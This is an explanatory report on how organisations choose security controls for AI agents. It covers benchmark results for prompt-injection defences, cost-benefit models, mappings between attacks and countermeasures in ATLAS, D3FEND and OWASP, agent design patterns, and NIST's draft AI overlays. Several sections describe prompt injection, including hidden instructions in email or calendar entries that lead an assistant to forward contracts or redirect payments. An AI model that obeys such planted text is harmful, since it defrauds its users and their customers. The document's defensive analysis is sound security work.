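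*CapLite* (2026) introduces a defence for agents that run on small language models and compares it with four other defences. Tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, are a measure of running cost.

| Defence | Tokens per test run | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 17,100 | 0 | about 29% |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 20 | about the same as CapLite |
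| DRIFT | 28,100 | 214 | 34.9% |
| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 435 | 35.7% |
| Progent | 63,400 | 676 | 40.6% |

CapLite's developers ran the comparison, so someone else should repeat it before a buyer relies on it. Taken at face value, the figures give good reason to prefer CapLite to CaMeL, which costs over five times as much for about the same usefulness and slightly worse security. The choice between CapLite and Progent is harder, because Progent finishes about 12 more tasks per hundred but lets through hundreds of attacks. An owner whose agent only answers questions about a product manual might well choose Progent, but an owner whose agent pays invoices almost certainly should not. The same measurements can lead these owners to different choices because they value a finished task and a successful attack differently.

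### Authority and access

A team may identify a worthwhile control but be unable to install it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that eight of the 41 defences require changing the prompt's structure and four require replacing the underlying language model. A company that rents a finished assistant from a supplier usually can't do either. Similarly, NVD notes that Ray has offered optional token authentication, which requires callers to present a secret credential, since version 2.52.0. Customers with older versions had to upgrade or put their own barrier around the software.

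Someone may have the access needed to apply a control but lack the authority to do so. The engineer who runs an email assistant could switch off its sending function in a minute, but might need the consent of a sales director who relies on it. Who can make that decision today is a fact about the company, but whether the company has given that power to the right person is a value judgement.

### Two invented email assistants

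In an invented example, two firms each run an email assistant that receives 100 hostile messages a year with hidden instructions. 5% of the messages succeed, so each firm has five successful attacks a year. The same ATLAS entry describes the attacks on both firms.

Assistant A can only answer its user. A successful attack gives the user a misleading summary and wastes some of their time, which costs $200. A's expected loss is $1,000 a year. Assistant B can also send email, so an attacker can make it forward a contract to a stranger or ask a customer to pay into a different bank account. Each successful attack on B costs $40,000, and the expected loss is $200,000 a year.

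Suppose a firm can have an employee approve all outgoing mail, at a cost of $30,000 a year. For B, this approval step would prevent 90% of the losses, or $180,000 a year, for a net gain of $150,000. The residual risk would be $20,000 a year. The step would do nothing for A, which sends no mail. Even a perfect control would be worth at most $1,000 a year to A.

B's owner could instead remove the sending function. This would prevent at most $200,000 in losses, but the firm would lose $250,000 worth of use from the assistant. It would be at least $50,000 worse off than if it had done nothing.

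The rule behind these results is to adopt a control when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost:

**n × p × L × r > c**

Here *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p* is the share that succeed, *L* is the loss from each success, *r* is the fraction of that loss the control prevents, and *c* is the control's yearly cost, including any lost usefulness. For B, human approval prevents an expected yearly loss of 100 × 0.05 × $40,000 × 0.9 = $180,000, well above its $30,000 cost. If several controls prevent more loss than they cost, the owner should choose the one, or the combination, with the largest gain after costs.

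The formula covers exposure, harm, effectiveness and cost, but it leaves out authority. It also treats a sure cost of $1,000 as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million. An owner who would go bankrupt after losing $1 million could reasonably pay more than the formula allows, as people do when they buy insurance.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the Gordon-Loeb model, a more general version from economics for firms that can choose how much to spend. In the model, a set of information worth *L* has a probability *v* of a breach, and spending *z* reduces that probability to *s(z,v)*, for a net benefit of (*v* − *s(z,v)*) × *L* − *z*. A firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Under the model's assumptions, which include diminishing returns, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. For B that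 would be about $74,000, enough to pay for human approval but not for the loss of the sending function. The 37% limit fails under some other assumptions, so it is better as a rough check than as a rule.

The model also implies that the most vulnerable asset does not always warrant the most spending. In the paper's hypothetical example, a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach should get $4 million of protection, while an equally valuable one with an 80% chance should get less. The example assumes that spending reduces the chance of a breach faster at the more vulnerable database. After $3 million, that database's chance of a breach is down to a little over 1%, and a fourth million would reduce the expected loss by only about $600,000. Other assumptions about how much spending reduces the chance of a breach would give a different order, so a ranking of vulnerabilities is not enough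 to decide how much to spend on each.

### Uncertain success rates and losses to other people

In practice, B's owner would not know that 5% of the attacks succeed, because test results for a single defence can vary widely. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a baseline defence called LLM-Judge let no attacks succeed in one test setting and 24.2% in another, with the same agent. With 100 hostile messages a year, those rates would cost B between $0 and $968,000 annually.

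The owner often doesn't need a precise success rate. Human approval saves more than it costs if more than about 0.83% of the attacks succeed, which is less than one success a year. An owner who is sure the rate is between 2% and 20% can adopt human approval without investigating further.

The decision is less comfortable when the plausible range includes the break-even point. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the success rate is only 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 23%. The average is still 5%, so approval still has an expected gain of $150,000. But in the more likely case, approval saves $18,000 and costs $30,000. After a quiet year, the owner would probably conclude that the money had been wasted, even though the decision was sound.

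Uncertainty can also change which control is best. Removing B's sending function is better than doing nothing once the success rate passes 6.25%. It is better than human approval only above 55%, because approval already prevents most of the loss and costs much less. Alternatives should therefore be compared with each other instead of each with doing nothing. If bored employees approve some messages without reading them and catch only half of the harm, the 55% threshold falls to 11%.

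The answer can change again if other people bear the losses. Suppose that $35,000 of each $40,000 loss falls on customers who pay a forged invoice and can't recover the money from the firm. B's owner then expects to lose $25,000 a year. Human approval would save the owner $22,500 and cost $30,000, so a purely self-interested owner would refuse it. Yet it would make the owner and customers together $150,000 better off.

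An extension of the Gordon-Loeb model adds the cost to outsiders to the firm's private cost, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to decide whose losses to count, and no taxonomy entry on prompt injection could settle that, however detailed. A firm may count its customers' losses because it cares about its customers or because the law makes it pay.

### Weaknesses defined as a missing control

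The names of some vulnerabilities seem to include the remedy. MITRE's *CWE-306* is titled "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", and authentication (checking who the user is) looks like the only possible remedy. If it were, the definition of a vulnerability would sometimes determine the control.

The definition, however, covers only functions that require "a provable user identity" or consume a lot of resources, so somebody must decide which functions those are before the label applies. A bank, for example, should require a login to open an account but not to look up its opening hours. MITRE tells designers to divide their software into anonymous, normal, privileged and administrative areas and then identify which need a proven identity. It also warns that automated tools may report false positives, because designers intend some functions to be open to everyone.

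So the objection is right that little argument remains about whether to have some form of authentication once someone has correctly applied the label. Most of the argument comes earlier, over whether the label applies, and it can last for years. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) began as a report that Ray 2.52.0 left token authentication off by default. The record's issuer withdrew it under the dispute policy of the CVE Program, which gives known vulnerabilities their standard numbers. The stated reasons were that it conflicted with the earlier record on Ray and "did not identify a valid vulnerability" under the vendor's own security model.

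Labels can also point to the wrong control. NVD lists the earlier Ray record as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests for them. A team that chose a control from this label alone might restrict the server's outgoing requests but leave the job interface open to unauthorized users.

### Controls worth having almost everywhere

Few security professionals would want to calculate an expected loss before installing software updates or keeping a backup. Some controls are so inexpensive and help against so many attacks that nearly every organisation should have them. Baselines and universal lists of controls rely on this, and they save a lot of work.

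The five premises still apply here, but they are true of nearly every organisation, so a standards body can check them once for everybody. The body still needs information about costs and typical losses, which it can't get from a list of attacks.

Calling too many controls essential is also a danger. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that no observation can disprove the claim that a measure is necessary for security. If a system without the measure has never suffered an attack, someone who favors the measure can reply that the attack hasn't happened yet. New attacks therefore add measures to the list, but no observation can remove one. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, says he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. His point is that no number of such years could show that short passwords are safe.

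The list of measures can eventually become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account protects the others when one leaks, so requiring each new password seems reasonable. But Herley, citing earlier work, notes that someone with 100 strong and distinct passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. He considers waste most serious when a measure keeps using up resources, especially human effort. Approving outgoing mail takes such effort repeatedly.

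Controls also overlap, so a firm that adopts every control correctly listed as worthwhile on its own can end up with too many. Suppose B's owner has adopted human approval and is considering a second control that also costs $30,000 and stops 90% of whatever loss remains. Without approval, the second control would have saved the firm a net $150,000 a year. With approval, only $20,000 of expected loss is left, so the second control would prevent $18,000 of loss and leave the firm $12,000 worse off.

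### Mitigations beside each entry

ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's lists all include mitigations, which save a team from having to invent remedies. A listed mitigation reflects expert opinion that a control can work against an attack in at least some systems, but it does not settle whether a particular team should adopt that control.

MITRE lists its advice in CWE-306 under the heading "Potential Mitigations", and the team still has to choose among them. In one of MITRE's examples, a researcher in 2021 found 86 cloud storage areas, holding data on US municipalities, that anyone could open without logging in. They exposed 1.6 million files, including tax documents and pictures of driving licences. MITRE suggests that the owner could have blocked public access or encrypted the data, and adds that other settings are available. Blocking public access is the obvious choice for tax documents, but it would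 break a public website that loads its pictures from the storage area.

The same problem arises with the invented assistants, even though the advice is better. OWASP recommends giving a model narrow permissions, which is excellent guidance for B. But A's permissions are already about as narrow as they can be, so its owner would learn nothing new from the recommendation.

A catalogue could go further by collecting information about the reader's system and calculating which controls are worth adopting. It would then supply most of the missing premises needed to choose a control, using facts from the reader.

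### Professional judgement

A sceptic could accept all of this and find it trivial. Philosophers have long observed that a description of how things are does not imply what anyone ought to do. Doctors use professional judgement every day to get from a medical textbook to a prescription, and security professionals can use theirs to choose a control for a listed vulnerability.

Judgement fills the gap in most real cases, and an experienced engineer would probably recommend approval for B within minutes. But the gap includes missing facts as well as the step from "is" to "ought". Two owners who agreed completely about values would still need to know whether outsiders' text reaches the model, what the assistant could do if that text misled it, and how much of the harm a person would catch.

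Experts also disagree more than the comparison with doctors suggests. Herley cites a survey by Ion and colleagues in which 231 computer security experts differed greatly on how important various pieces of advice were for ordinary users. He argues that when people justify measures with untestable claims, they can only compare whose assumptions seem more plausible. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since the experts may have had different users in mind, but that would be another unstated premise.

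Writing the premises down makes it possible to find out that they were wrong. Later events could contradict the claim that five attacks a year succeed and approval will stop 90% of them, but not the claim that B is insecure without human approval. If those figures are right, B would have at most one successful attack in about 4% of years without approval and about 91% of years with it. One year of records would therefore give the owner a fairly good idea of whether the $30,000 was well spent, provided that hostile messages keep arriving at the same rate and the staff notice when one succeeds.

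## Linking attacks to countermeasures

A firm that has settled those premises for one attack still has dozens of others to consider. A *mapping*, a recorded set of links between two lists, saves it some of the work. It is easiest to picture as a table in which each row is an attack technique, each column is a control, and a mark in a cell means that the control helps against the technique.

In a table that marks which controls help against which attacks, most rows and columns have several marks. Tight permissions help against prompt injection, stolen accounts and poisoned tools. A firm worried about prompt injection alone may want tight permissions, a filter on incoming text and a person who approves payments. The same mark could mean that a control prevents the attack, slows it down, detects it or limits the damage afterwards.

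### Links from expert judgement

MITRE relies on experts to judge which mitigations in ATLAS apply to each attack, and they usually add a sentence of explanation. Not all of these experts work for MITRE. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's project built new submission workflows to make it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies.

This method is fast, and it works for newly discovered attacks and for controls such as staff training, which don't act on any particular piece of software. But the quality of each link depends on who wrote it, which is why ATLAS has both detailed instructions and explanations that merely restate the attack. The finished table also doesn't show whether experts disagreed about a link.

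### Links through the object under attack

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques for ordinary networks, links attacks to defences more systematically, through the *digital artifacts* that both act on, such as passwords, files and emails. Its analysts record which artifacts an attack reads or changes and, separately, which artifacts a defence protects or inspects. Software can then infer a link between an attack and a defence that share an artifact, even if nobody has considered that pair. Digital Watch's *D3FEND 1.0 brings structured security graphs* describes a tool for drawing these links, with separate nodes for attacks, countermeasures and artifacts.

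The inferences are only as good as the descriptions they rely on. According to MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log*, analysts revised the entries for brute-force attacks in June 2022 to state more precisely what an intruder obtains by trial and error. A search from D3FEND's strong-password technique then found password-guessing attacks it had previously missed. In January 2023 MITRE fixed a bug that had produced some false and redundant links.

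A shared artifact is also fairly weak evidence that a defence works against an attack. File encryption and file theft both involve the file, for example, but encryption does little against an intruder who has logged in as a user who is allowed to open it.

So far D3FEND lists attacks on AI systems but mostly does not link them to countermeasures. MITRE imported the ATLAS techniques in December 2025 and updated them in July 2026, so D3FEND has an entry for prompt injection. But in August 2026 that entry still had a notice that there were "no artifacts defined on this offensive technique (yet)" and a request for contributions. The same notice appeared in *Indirect*, the entry for instructions planted in material that a model reads, and in *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*. Without an artifact the software cannot infer a countermeasure, so these entries only describe the attacks.

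D3FEND covers industrial equipment much better than AI models. In the same month as the ATLAS import, MITRE (2025) announced an extension with countermeasures specific to the controllers, sensors and actuators that run physical machinery. In 2026 MITRE added more countermeasures for hardware and spacecraft, including radiation hardening, but its log up to September lists none specific to AI models. D3FEND's funders, the National Security Agency and a cyber warfare office in the US defence department, may have needed the other extensions more urgently.

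Filling the gap will also require difficult choices, because prompt injection has several plausible artifacts. If analysts chose the email that carries the hidden instruction, the software would probably suggest email filtering, which D3FEND already includes and which an attacker can often evade by rewording the message. If they chose the account the agent acts through, the software would suggest account permissions, which is better advice for most agents. Until MITRE makes these choices, a firm can use D3FEND's ordinary countermeasures on an AI system but has to make the links itself.

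### Links by threat, component and role

The OWASP AI Exchange starts from a threat model, an account of how an attacker could reach a system and what they could do there, and lists controls under each threat. OWASP's *Input threats* covers attacks through the input of a running system. It names six controls that help against such attacks in general:

- monitoring how people use the model
- limiting the rate of requests
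- controlling who has access
- handling unusual inputs
- handling suspicious series of inputs
- hiding how confident the model is in its answers

OWASP attaches conditions to these links, and the conditions are often more useful than the links because they help a reader judge a system's exposure and a control's drawbacks. All six controls are much less effective if the attacker can practise on the same or a similar model elsewhere. A company that runs a freely downloadable model should therefore expect less protection from a rate limit than a company whose model is private. OWASP also warns against rate limits that could block an emergency dispatch system, and notes that some work, such as medical imaging, may already have a natural limit.

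A table that marks which controls address which attacks has no obvious place to show that a control helps against one attack but causes problems with another. Monitoring is one such control. OWASP says that an automatic response can reduce an attack's severity to zero if the system detects the attack with enough confidence, but an overly aggressive response will disrupt legitimate users. Monitoring can also create new vulnerabilities. Private data can leak from a log that contains the full text a model retrieved, so OWASP recommends logging document identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of the content) instead. An AI agent that monitors other agents can also be attacked.

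OWASP also compares its controls with existing standards. It judges that two controls in ISO 27002, an international information security standard, fully cover monitoring, but adds that they contain no details about the patterns of AI attacks. A company with ISO-compliant logging could easily count the monitoring control as met without ever looking for those patterns.

CoSAI's Risk Map links each risk to the components of an AI system and the controls that address it, and adds the role responsible for those controls. In the earlier example of assistant B, which can send email, the company that trained the model could train it to resist planted instructions, but only the firm that connected the assistant to a mailbox can remove its ability to send email. If the table had a single mark for prompt injection, each company could assume that the other was dealing with it. The map assigns controls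 to roles rather than individuals, so the firm still has to work out which of its employees can overrule the sales director.

### What a coverage chart leaves out

A firm can overstate its protection if it colours in every technique on its mapping for which it has a control and calls the result "coverage". In an invented example, four controls are available against four techniques, and a firm buys C1 and C3.

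| Technique | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Attempts stopped by C1 and C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | ✓ | | | ✓ | 90% |
| T2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | 20% |
| T3 | | ✓ | ✓ | | 50% |
| T4 | | | ✓ | | 80% |

C1 and C3 are the only pair that gives every technique a control, so coverage is 100%. But if attackers try the four techniques equally often, the firm stops only (90 + 20 + 50 + 80) ÷ 4 = 60% of attempts.

C2 looks redundant on the chart because C1 and C3 already cover both of the techniques it addresses. But if C2 stopped half of the attempts that get past them, the share stopped would rise from 20% to 60% for T2 and from 50% to 75% for T3, bringing the overall figure to about 76%. An equally strong C4 would raise the overall figure only to about 61%, because C1 already stops nearly all attempts at T1, yet the chart would be equally green whichever control the firm bought.

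Even 60% is too optimistic against an attacker who learns. Someone who notices that T2 usually works will keep using it, and the firm stops only 20% of those attempts.

Coverage charts show empty rows, which is useful to a firm with no controls against T4, but they are a poor measure of protection. The firm would do better to put a tested success rate, or at least a plausible range, in each cell and to look first at its weakest row.

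Defenders of ordinary networks have the same problem. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, describes a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense that counts the distinct ways of carrying out a technique, called "implementations". For example, an intruder can schedule a program on Windows with a command, a PowerShell script or a direct change to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. If a technique has eight implementations and a firm's rules detect two, the project reports coverage of 2/8, while a conventional chart could mark the technique green, as covered.

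The project also scores how hard each detection signal is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular filename may raise few false alarms, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file. A rule that looks for something every attacker must do is harder to evade, but it will raise many false alarms if ordinary programs do the same thing.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied the method to the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon and reports that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in all three measures. A firm that scores 2/8 could catch far more or less than a quarter of attacks, because intruders may strongly prefer the two methods it detects or the other six. The method would also be difficult to apply to prompt injection, because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways, whereas Windows has a limited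 number of ways to schedule a task.

### Turning ATLAS's links into rules

A more ambitious idea is to have a program work out how well a system's controls address each technique. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) compiles the links between techniques and mitigations in ATLAS into rules for this purpose.

An assessor first inspects the files in a software project and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). ATLAS's mitigations are too broad to check directly, so the researchers wrote their own table of the controls that count towards each one. Some controls are mandatory, and others can substitute for one another. The program calculates a mitigation's strength like this:

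**strength = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)**

It then rates the feasibility of each attack technique, also from 0 to 3. The researchers divided the mitigations for each technique into core and optional ones. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the technique gets a 3, which means most feasible. It gets a 0 only if every core mitigation has full strength and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

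Huang and colleagues first tested the logic of the scoring rules with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples. All 302 checks passed, confirming, among other things, that every combination of scores produces a rating and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. An auditor would want these guarantees, since a scoring system that penalized improvements would be worse than none. But the checks do not test whether ATLAS's links are correct.

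The researchers then applied the rules to five open-source AI projects. They rated 54 techniques using 15 of the framework's 62 controls, because evidence for the others is often missing from public code. When they hypothetically raised up to eight controls per project to the top score, a summary index of feasibility and impact fell by 7% to 18%. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the number of techniques with the lowest feasibility rating rose from zero to nine. Another 25 stayed at the highest rating because the changes did not supply the missing core mitigations.

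They also made real changes to copies of vLLM and KServe, another program for running AI models. After they added an automated code scan and an inventory of software components, one technique in each project moved to a lower rating. This modest result is believable because neither addition does much against most attacks on AI.

Nobody attacked the projects, so the study doesn't show that a technique rated 0 is harder to carry out than one rated 3. The ratings also depend heavily on the researchers' table. Suppose a mitigation has two mandatory controls, scored 3 and 1, and two substitutes, scored 0 and 2. If it is the only mitigation for an attack, three reasonable-sounding rules give very different answers:

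| Rule for combining the controls | Strength of mitigation | Feasibility of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' rule | 1 | 2 |
| Strict: every control is required | 0 | 3 |
| Permissive: any one control is enough | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on their five projects. Under the strict rule, every project got the worst possible score before and after the improvements. Under the permissive rule, the improvements reduced the index by 10% to 23%. The researchers call strictness a governance decision and suggest treating a rule as too strict if it gives more than, say, 90% of techniques the top rating in most of a set of test projects. That would keep the ratings varied enough to tell projects apart, but they could still all be wrong.

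The program always gives the same output for the same scores, but assessors can score the same project differently. A second assessor scored two of the projects from the same files and matched the first assessor's score in 18 of 30 cases. One assessor gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2. Most other disagreements were by a single point, which can still matter when a mitigation is only as strong as its weakest mandatory control.

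### An ontology of defensive work

*AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) starts from the defender's tasks. It is an *ontology*, a formal model of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, and it covers the work of building secure applications. The model has 259 elements in ten domains. Each objective states something that must be true, such as that a team knows which outside components its software contains. The model links each objective to at least one practice for achieving it and one mechanism for putting it in place, and can also specify evidence that the team has met the objective.

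Farinha derived the model from his own manual and checked it against 31 outside sources, ten of them about AI systems or agents. The model needed several new objectives but no new domain. For example, the risk of tampering with an agent's tools fitted under the existing objectives for outside software components.

A link from a requirement in a standard to an objective means that the objective expresses that requirement, while a link from a weakness means that meeting the objective helps to prevent that weakness. Farinha warns that neither kind of link proves that a team which meets the objective complies with the source.

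Farinha mapped most of the sources with scripted rules and his own review, but he first compared ATLAS and four other AI sources with the model by *text similarity*, a method in which software links two entries if their wording is close enough. The software linked 66% of the 404 entries in these five sources, short of the 70% target he had set beforehand. Several language models then reviewed the remaining 137 entries. Farinha corrected the results and concluded that the existing elements could accommodate these entries.

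This is weak support for the claim that the model covers ATLAS. In a spot check, Farinha judged 63% of 30 similarity links to be wrong, compared with 17% of 30 links from the mappings he had reviewed, so similar wording does not reliably show that a control stops an attack.

He tested the reviewed mappings against references that NIST had published independently. NIST pairs tasks in its Secure Software Development Framework with matching items in other standards, so paired items should map to the same objective in AppSec Core. They had the same main objective in 43% of 138 pairs, compared with 9% when he shuffled the pairs at random. The mappings are therefore informative, but two careful people would still often link the same item to different objectives.

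Earlier papers on the project reported agreement of 97% to 100% between the similarity links and outside references. Farinha now rejects those figures because randomly shuffled pairs score 97% to 98% on the same measure. Two items counted as agreeing if any of their links fell in the same domain, and each item had links in about half the domains. A mapping's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the score for random links.

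A separate study by Farinha provides some evidence of how well AppSec Core works. Farinha gave an AI coding agent security requirements from the manual and the model, and the share of security tests that its code passed rose from 77.4% to 93.0%. On a second benchmark, the share of solutions that worked and withstood the test attacks rose from 65% to 86%, compared with 85% for a prompt written with advance knowledge of the weaknesses being tested.

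Those are large improvements, and unlike the ratings of Huang and colleagues, they come from testing actual software. But they concern ordinary flaws in generated code, and the second benchmark checks only thirteen types of weakness, so they provide little evidence of how well the model handles attacks on AI systems. The system's selection of requirements is also still rough. When Farinha declared a change that added one ordinary software package, the system returned 32 requirements, including four about AI models and their providers that had nothing to do with the package. One person wrote the manual, the model and the mappings, and no independent expert has reviewed them.

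### Attacks with no dependable fix

Improving the links between attacks and countermeasures does not create missing controls. Prompt injection, for example, still has no fix as dependable as the one programmers have for SQL injection.

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. If its program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command, a malicious visitor can type text that the database will treat as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the database has already interpreted the command, it can only treat the text as a name, whatever it contains.

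David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained in December 2025 that a language model predicts the next token from the text so far, with no inherent boundary between data and instructions. A developer can label an email as data and train the model to respect the label. This makes prompt injection less likely to succeed, but the label and the training only influence the model's predictions. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison encourages people to wait for a complete fix that may never come. He prefers to think of the model as a deputy that an attacker can always confuse.

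Published defences against prompt injection have also weakened when determined testers set out to defeat them.

Much of the advice on prompt injection, including that of OWASP and David C, has therefore moved from preventing it to limiting its effects. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) turns this idea into the design principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any consequential action.

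One design pattern restricts an agent to a fixed set of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent, for example, might only be able to send a password reset link or show a customer their order. Text hidden in an order record can't influence the agent because the agent never reads the record, but this also means the agent can't answer questions about the order.

In another pattern, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their manager, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one message to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can still change the contents of the message, so the manager might get a false schedule.

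A third pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that has tools. A separate model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools sees only a label that stands for it. Ordinary software inserts the content at the end. If assistant B worked this way, an invoice with hidden instructions could not make the model with tools forward a contract to a stranger. But the invoice could still contain a fraudulent account number, which the system would pass along.

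An approval step can catch some of the remaining attacks. It works best if the employee sees the actual recipient, amount and account number, because a model compromised by an injection may also give the employee a misleading summary.

These designs also rule out requests such as "do what Maria asks in her last email". A firm that bought the assistant to handle such requests could accept more risk for mail from colleagues, but its security would then depend on nobody taking over Maria's account.

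Firms also need a way to stop an agent that has gone wrong, because it may keep acting while investigators read the logs. OWASP recommends having controls outside the agent that can revoke its credentials, disable its tools and isolate its session. If the firm has recorded which documents the agent retrieved, investigators can trace a planted instruction to the document that contained it and the account that added that document.

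A table that maps attacks to controls would be much more useful if it labelled each control as prevention, detection or containment instead of giving them all the same mark. A firm with three input filters for prompt injection has three marks in that row and may look well protected. If the same cleverly worded email gets past all three, the row contains no other control to limit what the agent does next.

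## NIST's control catalogue and its overlays for AI systems

A table of attacks and controls lists candidate controls, but a firm still has to choose a set for each system it runs. NIST has a procedure for this, which US federal agencies must follow for most of their systems and other organisations can adopt. An agency rates how much harm a failure of the system could do, takes a ready-made set of controls for that rating (a *baseline*) and adjusts it. It can also apply an *overlay*, a set of controls and guidance for one technology or use. NIST began a project to write overlays for AI in August 2025, but by December 2026 it had produced only an outline of the first one.

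### From an impact rating to a set of controls

Suppose a company wants to use software that reads job applications and scores the candidates. The company starts with FIPS 199, the federal standard for rating a system's impact, and judges how much harm would follow if the system failed to keep its information secret, correct or available. Limited harm is rated low, serious harm is rated moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm is rated high.

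A leak would expose the addresses and work histories of thousands of applicants, so the company rates confidentiality as moderate. False scores would turn away good candidates, so it rates integrity as moderate too. If the software stopped working, recruiters would have to read applications themselves for a few days, so it rates availability as low. The system takes the highest of these ratings, so it is a moderate-impact system.

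The rating measures how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. Software that accepts files from anyone on the internet gets the same rating as software that only staff can reach, if the same information is at stake. The company has to account for likelihood later, in its own risk assessment.

The company then turns to SP 800-53B, a companion to NIST's control catalogue that contains a security baseline for each impact level, so that it doesn't have to work through the whole catalogue one control at a time. NIST chose the controls in these baselines in 2020 for computer systems in general, so nothing in the moderate baseline is specific to software that learns from data.

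*Tailoring* is NIST's word for adjusting the baseline to a particular system. If a cloud supplier hosts the scoring software, the company can rely on the supplier for the locks and fire alarms in the data centre. It can replace a control it cannot use with another that gives similar protection, and add controls for risks the baseline does not cover. It also has to specify the many details that NIST leaves open in its controls.

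### The blanks in a control

RA-05, "Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning", shows how these blanks work. RA stands for the control's family, Risk Assessment. The main statement requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities and fix the real ones. The entry then has a discussion that explains the control, a list of related controls, and optional *enhancements*, which strengthen the control and are numbered in brackets.

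In the statement of RA-05, NIST leaves blanks for how often to scan and how quickly to make repairs, and each organization fills in its own values. NIST calls each blank an "organization-defined parameter". One company could choose to scan every day and another every year, and both could truthfully report that they have RA-05 in place.

An overlay can fill such gaps for a whole class of systems. NIST (2026), in its outline of the overlay for predictive AI, suggests that organisations scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The advice about changes is useful, because a company that scans only every January could replace its model in February and run it unexamined for eleven months. But the last part still leaves each organisation to choose its own interval.

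### How NIST builds an AI overlay

NIST first maps the attacks in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to a particular use of AI.

NIST's outline works through eleven controls and enhancements as examples. Five of them, including RA-05 and AC-06 (least privilege), are already in the moderate baseline, and NIST keeps these five because it has AI-specific guidance to add. The other six would be new to a company that had implemented only the baseline. One of these is SC-07(10), an enhancement that prevents people from smuggling information out of a system. NIST extends it to information about the model itself, which an attacker could use to plan further attacks.

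NIST adds little to these eleven controls. It rewords none of their requirements and suggests a value only for RA-05. All eleven get new discussion, which explains a control but does not require anything. An organisation that already had all eleven controls would therefore not have to do anything differently to apply this part of the overlay, though it would have a better idea of what to look for.

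NIST lists 48 more controls and enhancements that it may include, and it calls the list incomplete. Some are clearly relevant to AI, such as checking inputs, filtering outputs and *differential privacy*, which adds noise to data or results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The relevance of others, such as automatic voltage control, is less obvious, and NIST has not yet explained it.

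Like many of the links in ATLAS, the links between attacks and controls come with little explanation. Each entry ends with the numbers of the relevant attacks but has no field for how the control affects them. For RA-05, the numbers refer to two kinds of poisoning. A scanner that looks for outdated software would not detect altered training data. It might find a flaw that would let an intruder reach the data, and NIST may have had this in mind, but it does not say so.

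### Least privilege in two uses

NIST tailors the overlay to two business uses of predictive AI. In predictive maintenance, a model analyses sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and automatically creates work orders for repairs. The organisation later updates the model with records of the maintenance the equipment actually needed. In recruitment, a model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The organisation updates this model after interviews and hires. Either model may run on the organisation's own computers or on a supplier's, but the maintenance model uses the organisation's own data, while the recruitment model takes input from the public.

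In AC-06, one of the better entries, NIST extends least privilege to AI models, services and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model). It advises organisations to consider separate identities for the software that trains the model, the software that runs it and the software that monitors it. Each account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST marks the control as "continuous", meaning it applies throughout the system's life, and expects the necessary permissions to change over that time.

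The attack numbers in this entry also refer to poisoning, where the connection is easier to see. If the program that scores applicants shares an account with the program that retrains the model, an attacker who takes over the scoring program could also rewrite the training data. With separate accounts, the attacker would have to break into the retraining account too.

NIST wrote a single AC-06 discussion for both uses, so an organisation has to work out the actual permissions. One reasonable version would look like this:

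| Who or what needs access | Predictive maintenance | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | Read current sensor data; create work orders | Read new applications; write scores |
| Software that retrains the model | Read past sensor data and repair records | Read past applications and interview results |
| Software that monitors the model | Read predictions and logs | Read scores and logs |
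| Members of the public | None | Submit an application |

Under these permissions, the maintenance model cannot buy spare parts, and the recruitment model cannot read the personnel files of current staff or send rejection letters. An organisation might allow one of these actions for convenience. AC-06 would not determine whether it should, because the control depends on which tasks the organisation has assigned to the software.

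The last row matters most for security. An attacker would usually have to tamper with a sensor or get into the company's network to feed false data to the maintenance model, but anyone can feed data to the recruitment model by applying for a job. Least privilege does not stop a misleading application, because the public has permission to submit applications. The company also retrains the model on interview and hiring results, so applicants who learn to game the scores could influence later versions.

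Another of NIST's candidate controls, SI-10(05), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company could reasonably limit the maintenance system to data from its own sensors. The recruitment system has to accept files from applicants the company doesn't know, so the company could restrict only the file format. That would block some malicious files but not a false claim in an ordinary PDF.

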